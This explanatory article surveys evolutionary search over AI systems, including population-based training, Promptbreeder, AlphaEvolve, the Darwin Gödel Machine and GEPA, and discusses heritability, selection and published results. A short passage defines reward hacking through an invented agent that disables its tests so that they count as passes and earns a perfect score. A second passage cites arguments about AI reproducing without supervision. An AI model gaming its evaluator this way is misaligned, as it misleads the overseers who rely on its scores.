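# Search systems that copy, mutate and select AI agents

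## What these systems do and what evolution by selection requires

An evolutionary search system improves software by keeping several versions, copying some, changing the copies, measuring how well they perform, and using the measurements to choose which versions to copy next. Programmers have run such searches, called genetic algorithms, for decades. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) applied the method to neural networks that were still learning. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) applied it to prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied it to computer programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to coding agents, which are programs built around a language model that read, write and run code.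 In this case, that included the agents' own code.

In a hypothetical example of one turn of the loop, a laboratory has three coding agents, A, B and C, and tests them on 20 bug reports. A fixes 6 of the bugs, B fixes 9 and C fixes 5. A controller program selects one agent at random, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen, and picks B. The controller copies B's code into a new folder. A language model receives the log of B's failed attempts and adds a search tool to the copy, so that the agent can find a function without opening whole files. The controller then runs the edited copy, D, on the same 20 bug reports, and D fixes 11. It stores D with its score and a note that B was its parent, so the next turn starts with four agents.

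Each of the four is a *variant*, a member of the population being searched. Copying an existing variant to make a new one is called *forking*, or fission by writers who see the copy as reproduction. The language model that edited the copy is the *mutation operator*, a term for anything that changes a copy, even random noise added to a number. The bug reports and the program that scores the answers make up the *evaluator*, and the score is the variant's *fitness*. In biology, fitness is reproductive success itself, but here it influences how often a variant reproduces. The stored collection of variants is the *archive*. D's *lineage* is the chain of parents from D back to the starting variant, and B's *clade* is B with all its descendants.

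### Frozen models, scaffolds and test sets

A, B, C and D all run on the same *frozen model*, a language model whose weights (the numbers it acquired in training) the search does not change. The agents differ in their prompts, memory, tools and the code that controls what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding structure the *scaffold* and notes that "harness" is now a common word for it. The survey sorts self-improving agents by whether the model or the scaffold changes. Changing the scaffold is usually quicker and easier to undo, but changing the model consolidates the gain across tasks.

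Population-based training changes the model itself by copying weights between networks, each of which keeps learning between copies. The three later systems search with frozen models, which they use in different ways. AlphaEvolve's language models write the edits, but the program being tested can be ordinary mathematical code with no language model in it. In Promptbreeder, a language model both rewrites the prompts and answers the questions that test them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model powers an agent that repairs other people's code and rewrites its own. A better frozen model could therefore improve AlphaEvolve's edits without making any given program run better, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine it could raise the scores of agents whose scaffolds had not changed.

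The 20 bug reports form the *search set*, the tasks whose scores guide selection. Language models answer differently on different tries, so if the laboratory runs 80 turns and reports the highest score, that score will be partly luck and is likely to overstate the agent's ability. A *held-out set*, tasks not used for selection, gives a fairer estimate.

The results of Zhang and colleagues on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, give some idea of the gap between scores on search tasks and scores on held-out tasks. Their starting agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 14.0% of the 50 search tasks and 14.2% of the full benchmark, so the search tasks were not noticeably easier for it. The best agent solved 38.0% of the search tasks and 30.7% of the full benchmark. Most of the gain carried over to the full benchmark, but that benchmark includes the search tasks,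 so the score on held-out tasks alone might be a little lower.

Systems differ in whether they report the same score they use for selection. Fernando and colleagues scored prompts on training questions and reported accuracy on separate test questions. Jaderberg and colleagues went further by selecting their image generators on one automatic quality score and reporting a different one, because selecting on the reported score might have fitted the networks to it. This is hardly a concern for many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. If the task is to find a large graph with a certain property, for example, the evaluator checks the property and returns the size of the graph. The graph itself is the result, so it does not matter whether luck helped to find it.

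### Three conditions for evolution by natural selection

Whether a loop like this amounts to evolution depends on what evolution requires. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, a list that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. In plain words:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
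2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritable fitness).

Lewontin argued that the population will change while all three conditions hold. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, reproduces his later wording from 1985, which describes inheritance in terms of traits, saying that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. This version is more useful for asking about side effects because it applies to any trait, whether or not anyone wanted it. If agents with long prompts happen to score higher, and their offspring keep the long prompts, prompts will tend to lengthen.

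Lewontin pointed out that his principles require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. Copying a folder of Python files therefore qualifies. So does population-based training, which passes on weights that a network learned during training, although in an animal this would count as Lamarckian inheritance. The principles do not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, and selection is already under way if one divides faster. Likewise, in a system with a growing archive, a strong variant can spread without weak ones dying, as long as it is copied more often.

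The three coding agents meet the condition of variation, since A, B and C have different scaffolds and scores. They also reproduce at different rates depending on the trait that varies, because the controller gives high scorers better odds of becoming parents. If it drew parents with equal odds, some would still have more offspring than others, but only by chance, which biologists call drift. Inheritance is harder to establish from the design.

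*Heritability* is the extent to which differences between parents predict differences between their offspring. Suppose the controller forks agents A, B and C once each. If the parents scored 6, 9 and 5 and their children score 7, 10 and 5, heritability is high, because the better parents had the better children. If the children score 8, 7 and 8, it is close to zero, even though each child may share 99% of its code with its parent. Copying most of a parent's code doesn't guarantee that the child keeps the parent's advantage, since one bad edit can remove what made B good. The parents may also have barely differed, because the frozen model they all share may account for most of every score. Noise can hide a real difference or create the appearance of one. Lewontin noted that in a population at equilibrium under selection, the correlation in fitness between parents and offspring vanishes, whatever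 the mechanism of inheritance. Heritability therefore describes a particular population at a particular time, and researchers have to measure it.

If the heritability of performance turned out to be zero, selection could not accumulate improvements over generations. The system could still find good variants by making many and keeping the best, but choosing good parents would not help it make better children.

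### The four systems compared

| System | What the system copies | What changes the copy | What scores it | What happens to the parent and the losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training (2017) | A neural network's weights and its hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) | Random changes to the hyperparameters, followed by further training | Game rewards, translation quality or image quality, depending on the task | The parent carries on training; the copy overwrites a weaker network |
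| Promptbreeder (2023) | Usually two task-prompts plus a mutation-prompt, the instruction for rewriting them | A language model, applying one of nine operators | Accuracy on a random batch of 100 training questions | The winner of a paired contest stays; its mutated copy overwrites the loser |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A program, up to a whole file of code | A group of language models that propose edits | A function that the user writes, returning one or more scores | The parent can be drawn again from a database; weak or faulty programs may never enter it |
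| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's own code | The parent agent, working on a suggestion that another model draws from its test logs | Share of coding tasks solved | The parent stays in the archive; children that still work join it, and the system discards the rest |

Accounts of AlphaEvolve differ slightly on what happens to programs that score poorly. Novikov and colleagues print a six-line version of the loop that adds every child program to the database, but they write beside it that only "promising" solutions go back in. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which only correct programs that rank near the top return to the database.

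The larger difference is whether a system overwrites its weaker agents or stores them. Population-based training keeps a fixed number of networks, between 10 and 80 in the published experiments. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth receives the weights and settings of a network in the top fifth and loses whatever it had learned. A single score determines which networks are copied and which are overwritten. This is efficient if current scores predict later performance well, but wasteful if an overwritten network had started slowly and would have become useful.

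With an archive, a parent can outlive its offspring and reproduce long after them. Agent A, which fixed 6 of 20 bugs, may be forked for the first time sixty turns later, after the descendants of B have stopped improving. Seeds that lie dormant in the soil for years are a rough equivalent in nature. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine around this possibility, and every agent in its archive keeps some chance of selection. A child is admitted if it runs and can still edit code, so a mediocre but working agent can become an ancestor. In their run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, 51.3% of the children had that basic ability. The lineage of the best agent included two children that scored below their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have cut that lineage off, but it might have found another route, so this example shows what an archive permits without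 measuring how much it helps.

Promptbreeder overwrites losers, but for each unit it also keeps a list of the ancestors that were once the best in the population. One of its operators shows this list to the language model and asks it to add another prompt. An overwritten prompt on the list can therefore still serve as an example for new prompts, though the tournament can no longer copy it.

### Breeding rather than natural selection

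People decide much of how these searches work before they begin. AlphaEvolve's user supplies the evaluator and a starting program, and marks which blocks of code the system may change. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes many months of effort spent finding the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Promptbreeder evolves some of the instructions that mutate its prompts, but not the contest between pairs of variants, which its designers wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its agents the most control over mutation, since they write their own successors, but they cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

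AlphaEvolve's loop is closer to breeding than to natural selection, although *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a report on the system's mathematical results, describes the loop as mimicking natural selection. Both processes depend on variation and inheritance, and Darwin reasoned from the work of pigeon and cattle breeders to nature. But a breeder has a purpose and decides which animals reproduce, whereas in the wild nobody sets a standard, and traits spread when they lead to more surviving offspring.

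Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make this distinction for AI in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction; in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without that control. All four systems are breeder scenarios. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they liken it to domestication, because people with foresight choose the criteria and can select for docility if they want it. They doubt that even a ruthless market would favour "selfish" machines, but they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry again argues that the selection pressure and who controls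 reproduction are what matter.

By that test the four systems are firmly domestic, though people judge the variants less directly than a cattle breeder judges cattle. They write the standard down once, as a program, which then scores hundreds or thousands of variants that nobody may ever read. Selection favours whatever raises the score, which is not always what the evaluator's author intended. *Evaluator exploitation*, also known as reward hacking or objective hacking, is scoring well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. Suppose agent E in the invented laboratory has an edit that switches off the tests for each bug report, and the marking program counts a switched-off test as a pass. E scores 20 out of 20, and the controller gives it better odds of being forked than D, which actually fixed 11 bugs.

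## Population-based training, which copies neural network weights

Anyone who trains a neural network has to choose its hyperparameters, and a bad choice can ruin the run. One of the most important is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In 2017, teams commonly searched for good values in two ways. In random search, they trained many networks in parallel with random settings and kept the best. Alternatively, they trained networks one after another and used each result to choose the next settings, which generally produced better settings but took many times as long. With either method, they usually looked for one fixed setting or a simple schedule, although the learning rate that works best early in training is often too high later.

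Population-based training, designed by Jaderberg and colleagues, begins as a random search over training settings. While the networks are still training, it replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, so the settings can change during training. The whole search takes no longer than a single training run.

### One round of the algorithm

Every network goes through the same cycle at its own pace, with access to the other networks' scores and saved weights in shared storage:

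1. The network trains for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. A program scores it. The score can differ from the quantity that training improves directly. In the translation experiment, for instance, the search selected networks on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that ordinary training cannot usually target.
3. The program checks whether the network is ready, meaning that it has trained long enough since the last check for its settings to have had an effect. The interval was 2,000 training steps for translation and between 1 and 10 million steps of play for games.
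4. In the "exploit" step, the program compares a ready network with the rest of the population. If the network is weak, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger one.
5. After a copy, the "explore" step changes the copied hyperparameters, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules for the exploit step. One, truncation selection, is the bottom-fifth, top-fifth rule described earlier, with the parent drawn at random from the top group. Another picks a random opponent and copies it only if its average over the last ten games is higher and the difference is statistically significant under Welch's t-test. For image generators, they also tried a plain contest between two networks, which did slightly worse than truncation. The explore step either multiplies each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, or draws a new value from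 the original range. For image generators, the factors were 2.0 and 0.5.

Suppose that five networks are learning a video game and reach the check together. With five networks, the top and bottom fifths are one network each. All the numbers here are invented:

| Network | Learning rate | Score at first check | What the program does | New learning rate | Score at second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
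| P | 0.0010 | 310 | Nothing | 0.0010 | 350 |
| Q | 0.0004 | 520 | Copies it to S | 0.0004 | 600 |
| R | 0.0002 | 450 | Nothing | 0.0002 | 480 |
| S | 0.0020 | 120 | Overwrites it with Q, then multiplies the rate by 1.2 | 0.00048 | 640 |
| T | 0.0006 | 400 | Nothing | 0.0006 | 470 |

Immediately after the copy, S plays exactly as well as Q, because the learning rate has no effect until training resumes. By the second check S has pulled ahead, perhaps because its learning rate is better or because it was lucky. P is now the weakest, so the program overwrites it with S. Three of the five networks now have weights derived from Q's.

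Repeated copying can leave the whole population descended from one founder. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an image-generation run and an Atari run, and in each run every final network descended from a single starting network. They noted that the number of founding lineages can only fall, since each copy has one parent, but several large branches survived for a long time before one took over.

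### What a copy inherits

The copy receives everything its parent has learned. If Q has worked out where the reward is in a maze, S doesn't have to explore the maze again. A network that finds a useful strategy by luck can also pass it to the rest of the population within a few rounds. An agent with frozen weights can pass on what it learns only through code, prompts or stored notes.

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, put this into symbols. They write a network as a pair (θ, h), where θ stands for the weights and h for the hyperparameters. If the parent is (θ\*, h\*), the copy is

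θ′ = θ\*, h′ = h\* + σξ,

where ξ is a random draw and σ sets the size of the mutation. The weights pass over unchanged, and deliberate mutation touches only the hyperparameters. In their version any network can be the parent, with a probability proportional to exp(F), where F is its fitness. A network whose fitness is one unit higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

Variation in the weights comes from training. After copying, the parent and the copy keep learning with different settings and different random experience, so their weights drift apart. Later copies inherit these changed weights.

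Borghi and colleagues also prove that a very large population follows equations much like those biologists use for selection and mutation, provided the weights adjust much faster than the hyperparameters change. If there is one best hyperparameter setting and selection is strong enough, the population's average moves towards it. But the proof relies on each network's weights settling into a state that depends only on its hyperparameters, so that it makes no difference which weights a copy inherited. Real networks seldom have time to settle between checks, so the inherited weights matter a good deal, and a network's score at a check can be a poor guide to how well its hyperparameters would eventually perform.

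### The results of 2017

The first experiments mostly compared the method with random search on the same number of networks. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes and similar tasks, a population of 40 raised the best network's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, a population of 80 raised it from 147% to 181%. For English-to-German translation, the baseline was a heavily hand-tuned schedule, and a population of 32 raised the BLEU score on the test set from 22.30 to 22.65. The search found a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one, with a sharp early rise followed by a long decline.

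Population-based training beat random search on all four Atari games with 20 or more networks, but with ten it won on two and lost on two. Jaderberg and colleagues attributed the weaker results of small populations to the search being greedy, since it can get stuck when too few alternatives are left to copy.

Another experiment, with 20 networks on four DeepMind Lab levels, tested whether the benefit came from the weights or the hyperparameters. Copying and perturbing only the hyperparameters beat random search on one level, copying only the weights beat it on two, and doing both beat it on all four. Hyperparameters might work less well when copied alone because a learning rate that suits a well-trained network may not suit a weak one. In a further test, the settings found by the end of training did less well when held fixed from the start, so part of the gain came from changing them during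 training.

### Selection for quick gains

A copy starts with almost the same score as its parent, but that score doesn't show how much the copy can still improve. For example, a high learning rate makes the weights keep overshooting good values, which holds the score down but lets training move them far from where they started. Cutting the rate lets the weights settle and usually raises the score sharply, but it also makes it harder for training to leave a mediocre solution for a better one.

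Two networks might start with identical weights and 60% accuracy. The program cuts the learning rate of one, which reaches 66% at the next check and would eventually level off at 70%. The other keeps its high rate and reaches only 62%, but would have finished at 76% if its rate had been cut much later. The program overwrites the second network at the check, before it can reach that accuracy. The same thing can happen at every check, and multiplying the rate by 0.8 ten times leaves it at about a tenth of its starting value.

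In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) compared population-based training with a well-known hand-tuned learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. The hand-tuned schedule raises the learning rate over the first five passes through the data, holds it steady, and divides it by ten at passes 30, 60 and 80. Population-based training began lowering the learning rate almost at once. To compare the schedules fairly, Dalibard and Jaderberg trained new networks from scratch on each one. Networks trained on the hand-tuned schedule reached 76.6% accuracy on the test images, while those trained on the schedules from population-based training reached 71.7%. Since the new networks inherited no weights, the schedules must account for most of the gap.

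### Selecting on the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's Faster Improvement Rate PBT (FIRE PBT) divides the population into groups. One group selects for current accuracy, as in standard PBT. A second selects for weights that would improve quickly if trained with the first group's settings.

An extra worker called an evaluator measures the fitness of a network in the second group. It copies that network's weights and the hyperparameters of the best network in the first group, then trains. The faster the evaluator's score rises, the higher the fitness of the network that supplied the weights. A network with a high learning rate and a poor score can therefore have high fitness if its copy improves quickly at a lower rate. If the evaluator outperforms the network that supplied the hyperparameters, that network copies the evaluator's weights. More groups can feed the second in the same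 way, so that the winning weights are trained with a series of hyperparameters that form a schedule. The method is an early example of selecting parents by how well their descendants perform.

Weak networks often improve fastest because they have more to learn, so the program compares two training curves only from the point where the lower one reaches the other's starting score. The program also assumes, as Dalibard and Jaderberg acknowledge, that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

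On ImageNet, where the search tuned only the learning rate, FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, nearly five points better than ordinary population-based training and level with the hand-tuned schedule. On two simulated walking tasks, Ant and Humanoid, it learned faster and reached higher final scores than both ordinary population-based training and random search, with three runs of each method. In these tests, it therefore corrected the greediness of ordinary population-based training. A 50-worker experiment used about 200 TPU-core-days (one TPU-core-day is one core of Google's AI chips running for a day), compared with about 4 for training a single network. Users must also decide how many groups and evaluators to have.

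In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider FIRE PBT's assumption about improvement rates a strong one. They left the method out of their experiments because it has no public code and its paper omits some details, so its results have been checked less than one would like.

Their experiments confirm the problem in a different setting. They trained populations of 32 on five simulated robot tasks, with a round of copying every million steps. After 50 million steps, population-based training was ahead of random search or close to it on most tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five. On Walker2D, a two-legged walker, the score for population-based training rose only from 3,822 to 3,870 over those 950 million steps, while the score for random search rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

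Early cuts in the learning rate caused only part of the problem. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every hyperparameter and copied only weights, the population could still fall behind 32 networks trained separately. Repeated copying had filled it with closely related networks stuck on the same solution. In the Humanoid task, for example, running on one leg scores well enough that a network would lose significant reward by giving it up.

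Their remedy is to let some networks train longer before judging them. Four groups of eight networks undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. If a network from a slower group beats a weak one in a faster group, the program replaces the weak network's weights and hyperparameters with those of the better one. In the other direction it copies only the weights, which keeps prematurely low learning rates out of the slower groups. This version beat random search on all five tasks at a billion steps and scored 9,545 on Walker2D. Waiting tests a network more directly than predicting from its learning curve, but slower groups also leave poor networks running longer.

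### Use in 2025 and 2026

Population-based training is still used mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Doulazmi and colleagues describe it as popular there and cite *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) as an example. It is much less common for language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues say in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) that it "has seen little use" in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, and describe their work as one of the first systematic studies.

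One study used population-based training on eight copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. It compared them with eight copies trained separately for the same time on the same hardware. Because scores on such tasks are noisy, the study made replacement harder. A network in the bottom quarter loses its weights only if it trails the best by more than 5% of the best score or one standard deviation of the population's scores, whichever is larger. Otherwise it keeps its weights but may get new hyperparameters. Saved copies from earlier in the run can also become parents, so they serve partly as an archive.

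On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks, population-based training raised average test accuracy across the eight models from 49.3% to 60.6%. The gain was smaller for the model with the best validation score, which is usually the only one kept. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 62.0%. On the harder test set of AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the model chosen this way scored higher with separate training (68.4%) than with population-based training (64.2%).

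Xu and colleagues also tested copying and mutation separately. On Nemotron, mutation without copying averaged only 52.2%. On a set of logic puzzles with well-tuned starting settings, copying without mutation did as well as both together. With poor starting settings, the separately trained models deteriorated to an average of 40.9%, copying alone kept the average at 70.1%, and adding mutation raised it to 76.4%. Copying weights therefore accounted for most of the improvement in these runs, and mutation helped when the starting settings were poor. Most of these comparisons rest on one population per condition, although a second full run on Nemotron gave a similar 59.8%. The advantage lasted to the end of the runs, which took 66 hours, or 90 for one benchmark. On the robot tasks, however, greediness became clear only when training went on far longer than usual.

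## Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts and the instructions that mutate them

Promptbreeder mutates a prompt by giving it to a language model with an instruction to rewrite it, because a prompt can't be changed with simple arithmetic the way population-based training can change a learning rate. The wording of that instruction affects how good the new prompts are, and nobody knows the best wording in advance. Fernando and colleagues therefore let the search change the rewriting instructions too.

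### The contents of a unit

Each member of Promptbreeder's population, called a unit of evolution, usually holds three texts. Two are *task-prompts*. The language model reads a question with the first and writes out its reasoning, then reads the second and gives a final answer. The third is a *mutation-prompt*, an instruction for rewriting the task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". In the "few-shot" version, a unit also holds two or three worked examples that ended in correct answers.

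If P is a task-prompt and M a mutation-prompt, the new task-prompt is

P′ = LLM(M + P),

where the plus sign means placing one text after the other. The search can rewrite a mutation-prompt in the same way, using a fixed instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M).

H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction".

To start a run, the user writes a short description of the problem. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, the description was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program combines this with a random mutation-prompt from a list of 56 and a random "thinking style" from a list of 39, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?", and sends the result to the model. The model's reply becomes a task-prompt. Each unit contains two task-prompts made this way and a mutation-prompt. Many of the starting mutation-prompts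 are deliberately odd, to make the first population varied.

### One prompt through a generation

The later conference version by Fernando and colleagues illustrates the process with four units, simplified to one task-prompt each:

| Task-prompt | Mutation-prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Make up a systematic answer that makes you look quite clever" | "Change this instruction to make it more fun" | 0.2 |
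| "Draw a diagram representing the math problem" | "Mutate the prompt with an unexpected twist" | 0.4 |
| "Let's think step through this maths problem" | "Modify the instruction like no self-respecting LLM would" | 0.1 |
| "SOLUTION:" | "Consider how a better teacher would put this" | 0.9 |

The first task-prompt came from the thinking style "Let's think step by step", the instruction to make things more fun, and the description "Solve this math word problem". Suppose the program now draws this unit for a contest with the third one. The first unit wins by 0.2 to 0.1, although it would have lost to either of the others. The program replaces the third unit with a copy of the first and picks a mutation operator for the copy. If it picks the standard one, the language model receives "Change this instruction to make it more fun", followed by the prompt about looking clever, and writes a new task-prompt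 for the copy. The original keeps its task-prompt, and both units now have the instruction to make things more fun.

In the main experiments, the program randomly paired all 50 units for 25 contests in each generation. Each score was based on only 100 questions, so the worse unit sometimes won by luck. If two prompts would score 80% and 84% on the whole training set, the better one would win only about three in four contests between them.

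### The mutation operators

Each of the nine operators has an equal chance of changing a given copy. For a run on GSM8K, Fernando and colleagues report how often a child scored higher than its parent:

| Operator | What the language model receives | Children that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Either the parent's mutation-prompt and task-prompt, or just the problem description and the words "A list of 100 hints" | 12% |
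| Population list | The current task-prompts in random order, without near-duplicates | 10.7% |
| Ranked list | The same prompts from worst to best, with the unit's mutation-prompt in the heading | 12.7% |
| Lineage | Ancestors that were once the best in the population, in order of date | 26% |
| New mutation-prompt | The problem description and a thinking style | 42% |
| Rewritten mutation-prompt | H and the parent's mutation-prompt | 23% |
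| Lamarckian | Reasoning that led to correct answers, with a request to guess the instruction behind it | 6.3% |

The two operators that Fernando and colleagues call hypermutation produce a mutation-prompt and immediately apply it to the unit's task-prompt. After any operator, there is a 10% chance that a task-prompt from another unit, usually a high-scoring one, replaces one of the copy's own. Few-shot runs also replace old worked examples with new ones.

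In early tests, the language model did not understand the scores in the population list and tended to copy existing entries, so Promptbreeder leaves the scores out. When the list ran from worst to best, the model wrote new prompts that were too similar to the last entries. Fernando and colleagues then falsely told the model that the list ran from best to worst, which seemed to make its prompts more varied.

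The Lamarckian operator asks the model to guess the instruction behind a parent's output, and offspring can inherit that guess. In one case, the parent's reasoning repeated a task-prompt that began "Solve like a pro!" and listed four steps, from reading carefully to double-checking. The reasoning also contained an irrelevant question about the words "Good work". The model's guess kept the four steps, added advice to break the question down, and left out the irrelevant question.

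The success rates in the table may overstate how often mutations improve prompts. If each score comes from a new batch of 100 questions, an exact copy would beat its parent a little under half the time by chance. The 42% for new mutation-prompts may therefore include few real improvements, and the lower rates suggest that most of the other rewrites made prompts worse.

### Indirect selection of mutation-prompts

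The program copies a mutation-prompt only as part of a unit whose task-prompts have won a contest, and never scores the mutation-prompt itself. If a mutation-prompt tends to produce good task-prompts, units that carry it should win more often later on and spread it. Fernando and colleagues relate this to the evolution of evolvability, a biological term for changes in how readily a population produces useful variation.

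Mutation-prompts differed in quality, so there were better ones to select. The best in a GSM8K run improved a task-prompt 24% of the times the program applied it, and the worst of the six that Fernando and colleagues list did so 3.4% of the time. But the program rarely used the mutation-prompts it had copied. With 25 contests per generation, a run of 20 to 30 generations makes 500 to 750 copies. At most one copy in nine comes from applying an inherited mutation-prompt directly to its task-prompt, which is about 55 to 85 per run, or one or two for each of the 50 places in the population. Used twice, a mutation-prompt with a 24% success rate would fail both times more often than not, so the search could hardly distinguish it from a poor one.

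Task-prompts affect a unit's success much more directly than mutation-prompts do. In the four-unit example, "SOLUTION:" scores 0.9 and would win nearly every contest, so the instruction about a better teacher would spread with it whether or not it was useful. If a unit and its copies always win, they can double in number each generation and fill a population of 50 in six generations. A run therefore has time for only a handful of takeovers, and a mutation-prompt can spread in each of them because of the task-prompts in its unit. Swapping task-prompts between units weakens this link a little, but it can also separate a good mutation-prompt from the prompts it produced.

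The most successful mutation-prompts suggest modest progress at best. The top one, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", differs from H only in spelling. Another, about explaining the instruction to a child, was nearly identical to one on the starting list. Writing a new mutation-prompt from scratch succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 23% for rewriting the inherited one. If selection had steadily improved the inherited mutation-prompts, rewriting them would probably have succeeded more often than starting from scratch.

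### The ablations

Fernando and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of Promptbreeder at a time to see how much worse it performed. They tested hypermutation, the Lamarckian operator, the varied starting task-prompts and the random choice of starting mutation-prompts, in runs of only 10 units and 200 evaluations. Removing a part usually lowered the scores, and the varied starting task-prompts mattered most. On GSM8K, though, starting every unit with the same mutation-prompt, H, worked better than choosing one at random from the list.

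Promptbreeder was also tested on ETHOS, a set of online comments that the model had to classify as hate speech or not. To make the test harder, the researchers gave the system only the description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. Without the Lamarckian operator, it scored 64.6%. This drop makes sense because correct answers were now the main clue to what the task was. With that operator but without the other three parts, the system scored 68.7%. Restoring hypermutation raised the score to 70.4%, and restoring the varied starting mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. The varied starting task-prompts account for the remaining 7.9 points. Hypermutation made the smallest difference, and its 1.7-point gain could be noise.

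Even a large effect would not have shown that indirect selection works, because removing hypermutation stops new mutation-prompts from appearing but leaves selection among the old ones. None of these ablations isolates selection. Researchers could do so by keeping hypermutation and shuffling the mutation-prompts among the units after every generation, so that none could benefit from the task-prompts it had helped to write. Another system provides some evidence for the general idea. In *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods*, Coward et al. (2024) let a parameter that controls mutation also mutate itself, and found that population-based training became less sensitive to its starting hyperparameters.

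### Results on PaLM 2-L

Fernando and colleagues ran the main experiments on PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. They compared Promptbreeder with Plan-and-Solve, a handwritten prompt that tells the model to make a plan first, and with a prompt from Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an earlier automatic search. When the prompts included no worked examples, Promptbreeder beat both on all eight arithmetic and common-sense benchmarks. On GSM8K it scored 83.9%, against 77.9% for APE, 60.5% for the better version of Plan-and-Solve and 80.2% for OPRO, another automatic search from 2023. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, it scored 62.2%, and the best competitor scored 45.7%. On two easy arithmetic sets it led by two percentage points or less.

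These comparisons favour Promptbreeder somewhat, because it searched separately for each benchmark while the competing prompts stayed the same across benchmarks. The APE prompt came from a search on two of the arithmetic sets. Most Promptbreeder searches also took a lot of computation, using 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations of 100 questions each, or 100,000 to 200,000 answers.

Some of the winning prompts read like good advice, but others do not. The one behind the GSM8K result was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second task-prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." In few-shot runs the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense, because the worked examples largely determined the score and there was little selection for sensible prompts. The starting description for CommonsenseQA wrongly called its questions maths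 problems, and the winning prompts, which scored 85.4%, kept the mistake.

Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder can change how it makes mutants but not how it evaluates them. A better mutation-prompt can therefore help the search raise its score faster, but it cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. The order in which the model applies the prompts is also fixed.

### GEPA, which rewrites prompts from written feedback

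When Promptbreeder's language model rewrites a prompt, it does not know which questions the prompt got wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search that supplies this information. GEPA works on systems in which a language model performs several jobs, each with its own prompt, such as writing a search query and then summarising the results. One round has five steps:

1. The program picks a stored variant, meaning a full set of prompts for the system, and chooses one prompt to change.
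2. It runs the system on three training tasks and records the reasoning, the tool calls and the scores. The evaluator adds written feedback, such as a list of documents that the system failed to find.
3. A language model reads the old prompt with these records and writes a new one. A fixed instruction tells it to include facts specific to the task and any strategy that could work again.
4. The system tries the same three tasks with the new prompt. If its score does not rise, the program discards the new variant.
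5. Otherwise, the program tests the variant on a larger validation set and stores it with its scores and its parent.

For questions that require two searches, the starting prompt contained only a request for a second query. GEPA's version is a full page long and includes advice to search for what the first documents left out, with the example of a question about a region when the first search found only a small parish within it. Promptbreeder could have produced such advice only by luck or from the model's general knowledge. But GEPA never changes the instruction in step 3, so it has no equivalent of Promptbreeder's evolving mutation-prompts.

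The second half of the name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to how the program picks parents, which must have the highest score on at least one validation task. Suppose K is best on three of four tasks and L is best on the fourth, while M comes second on all four. The program picks K with a probability of three quarters and L with one quarter. It never picks M, even if M's average is well above L's, because L does one task better than any other variant. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the variant with the best average.

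### GEPA and reinforcement learning

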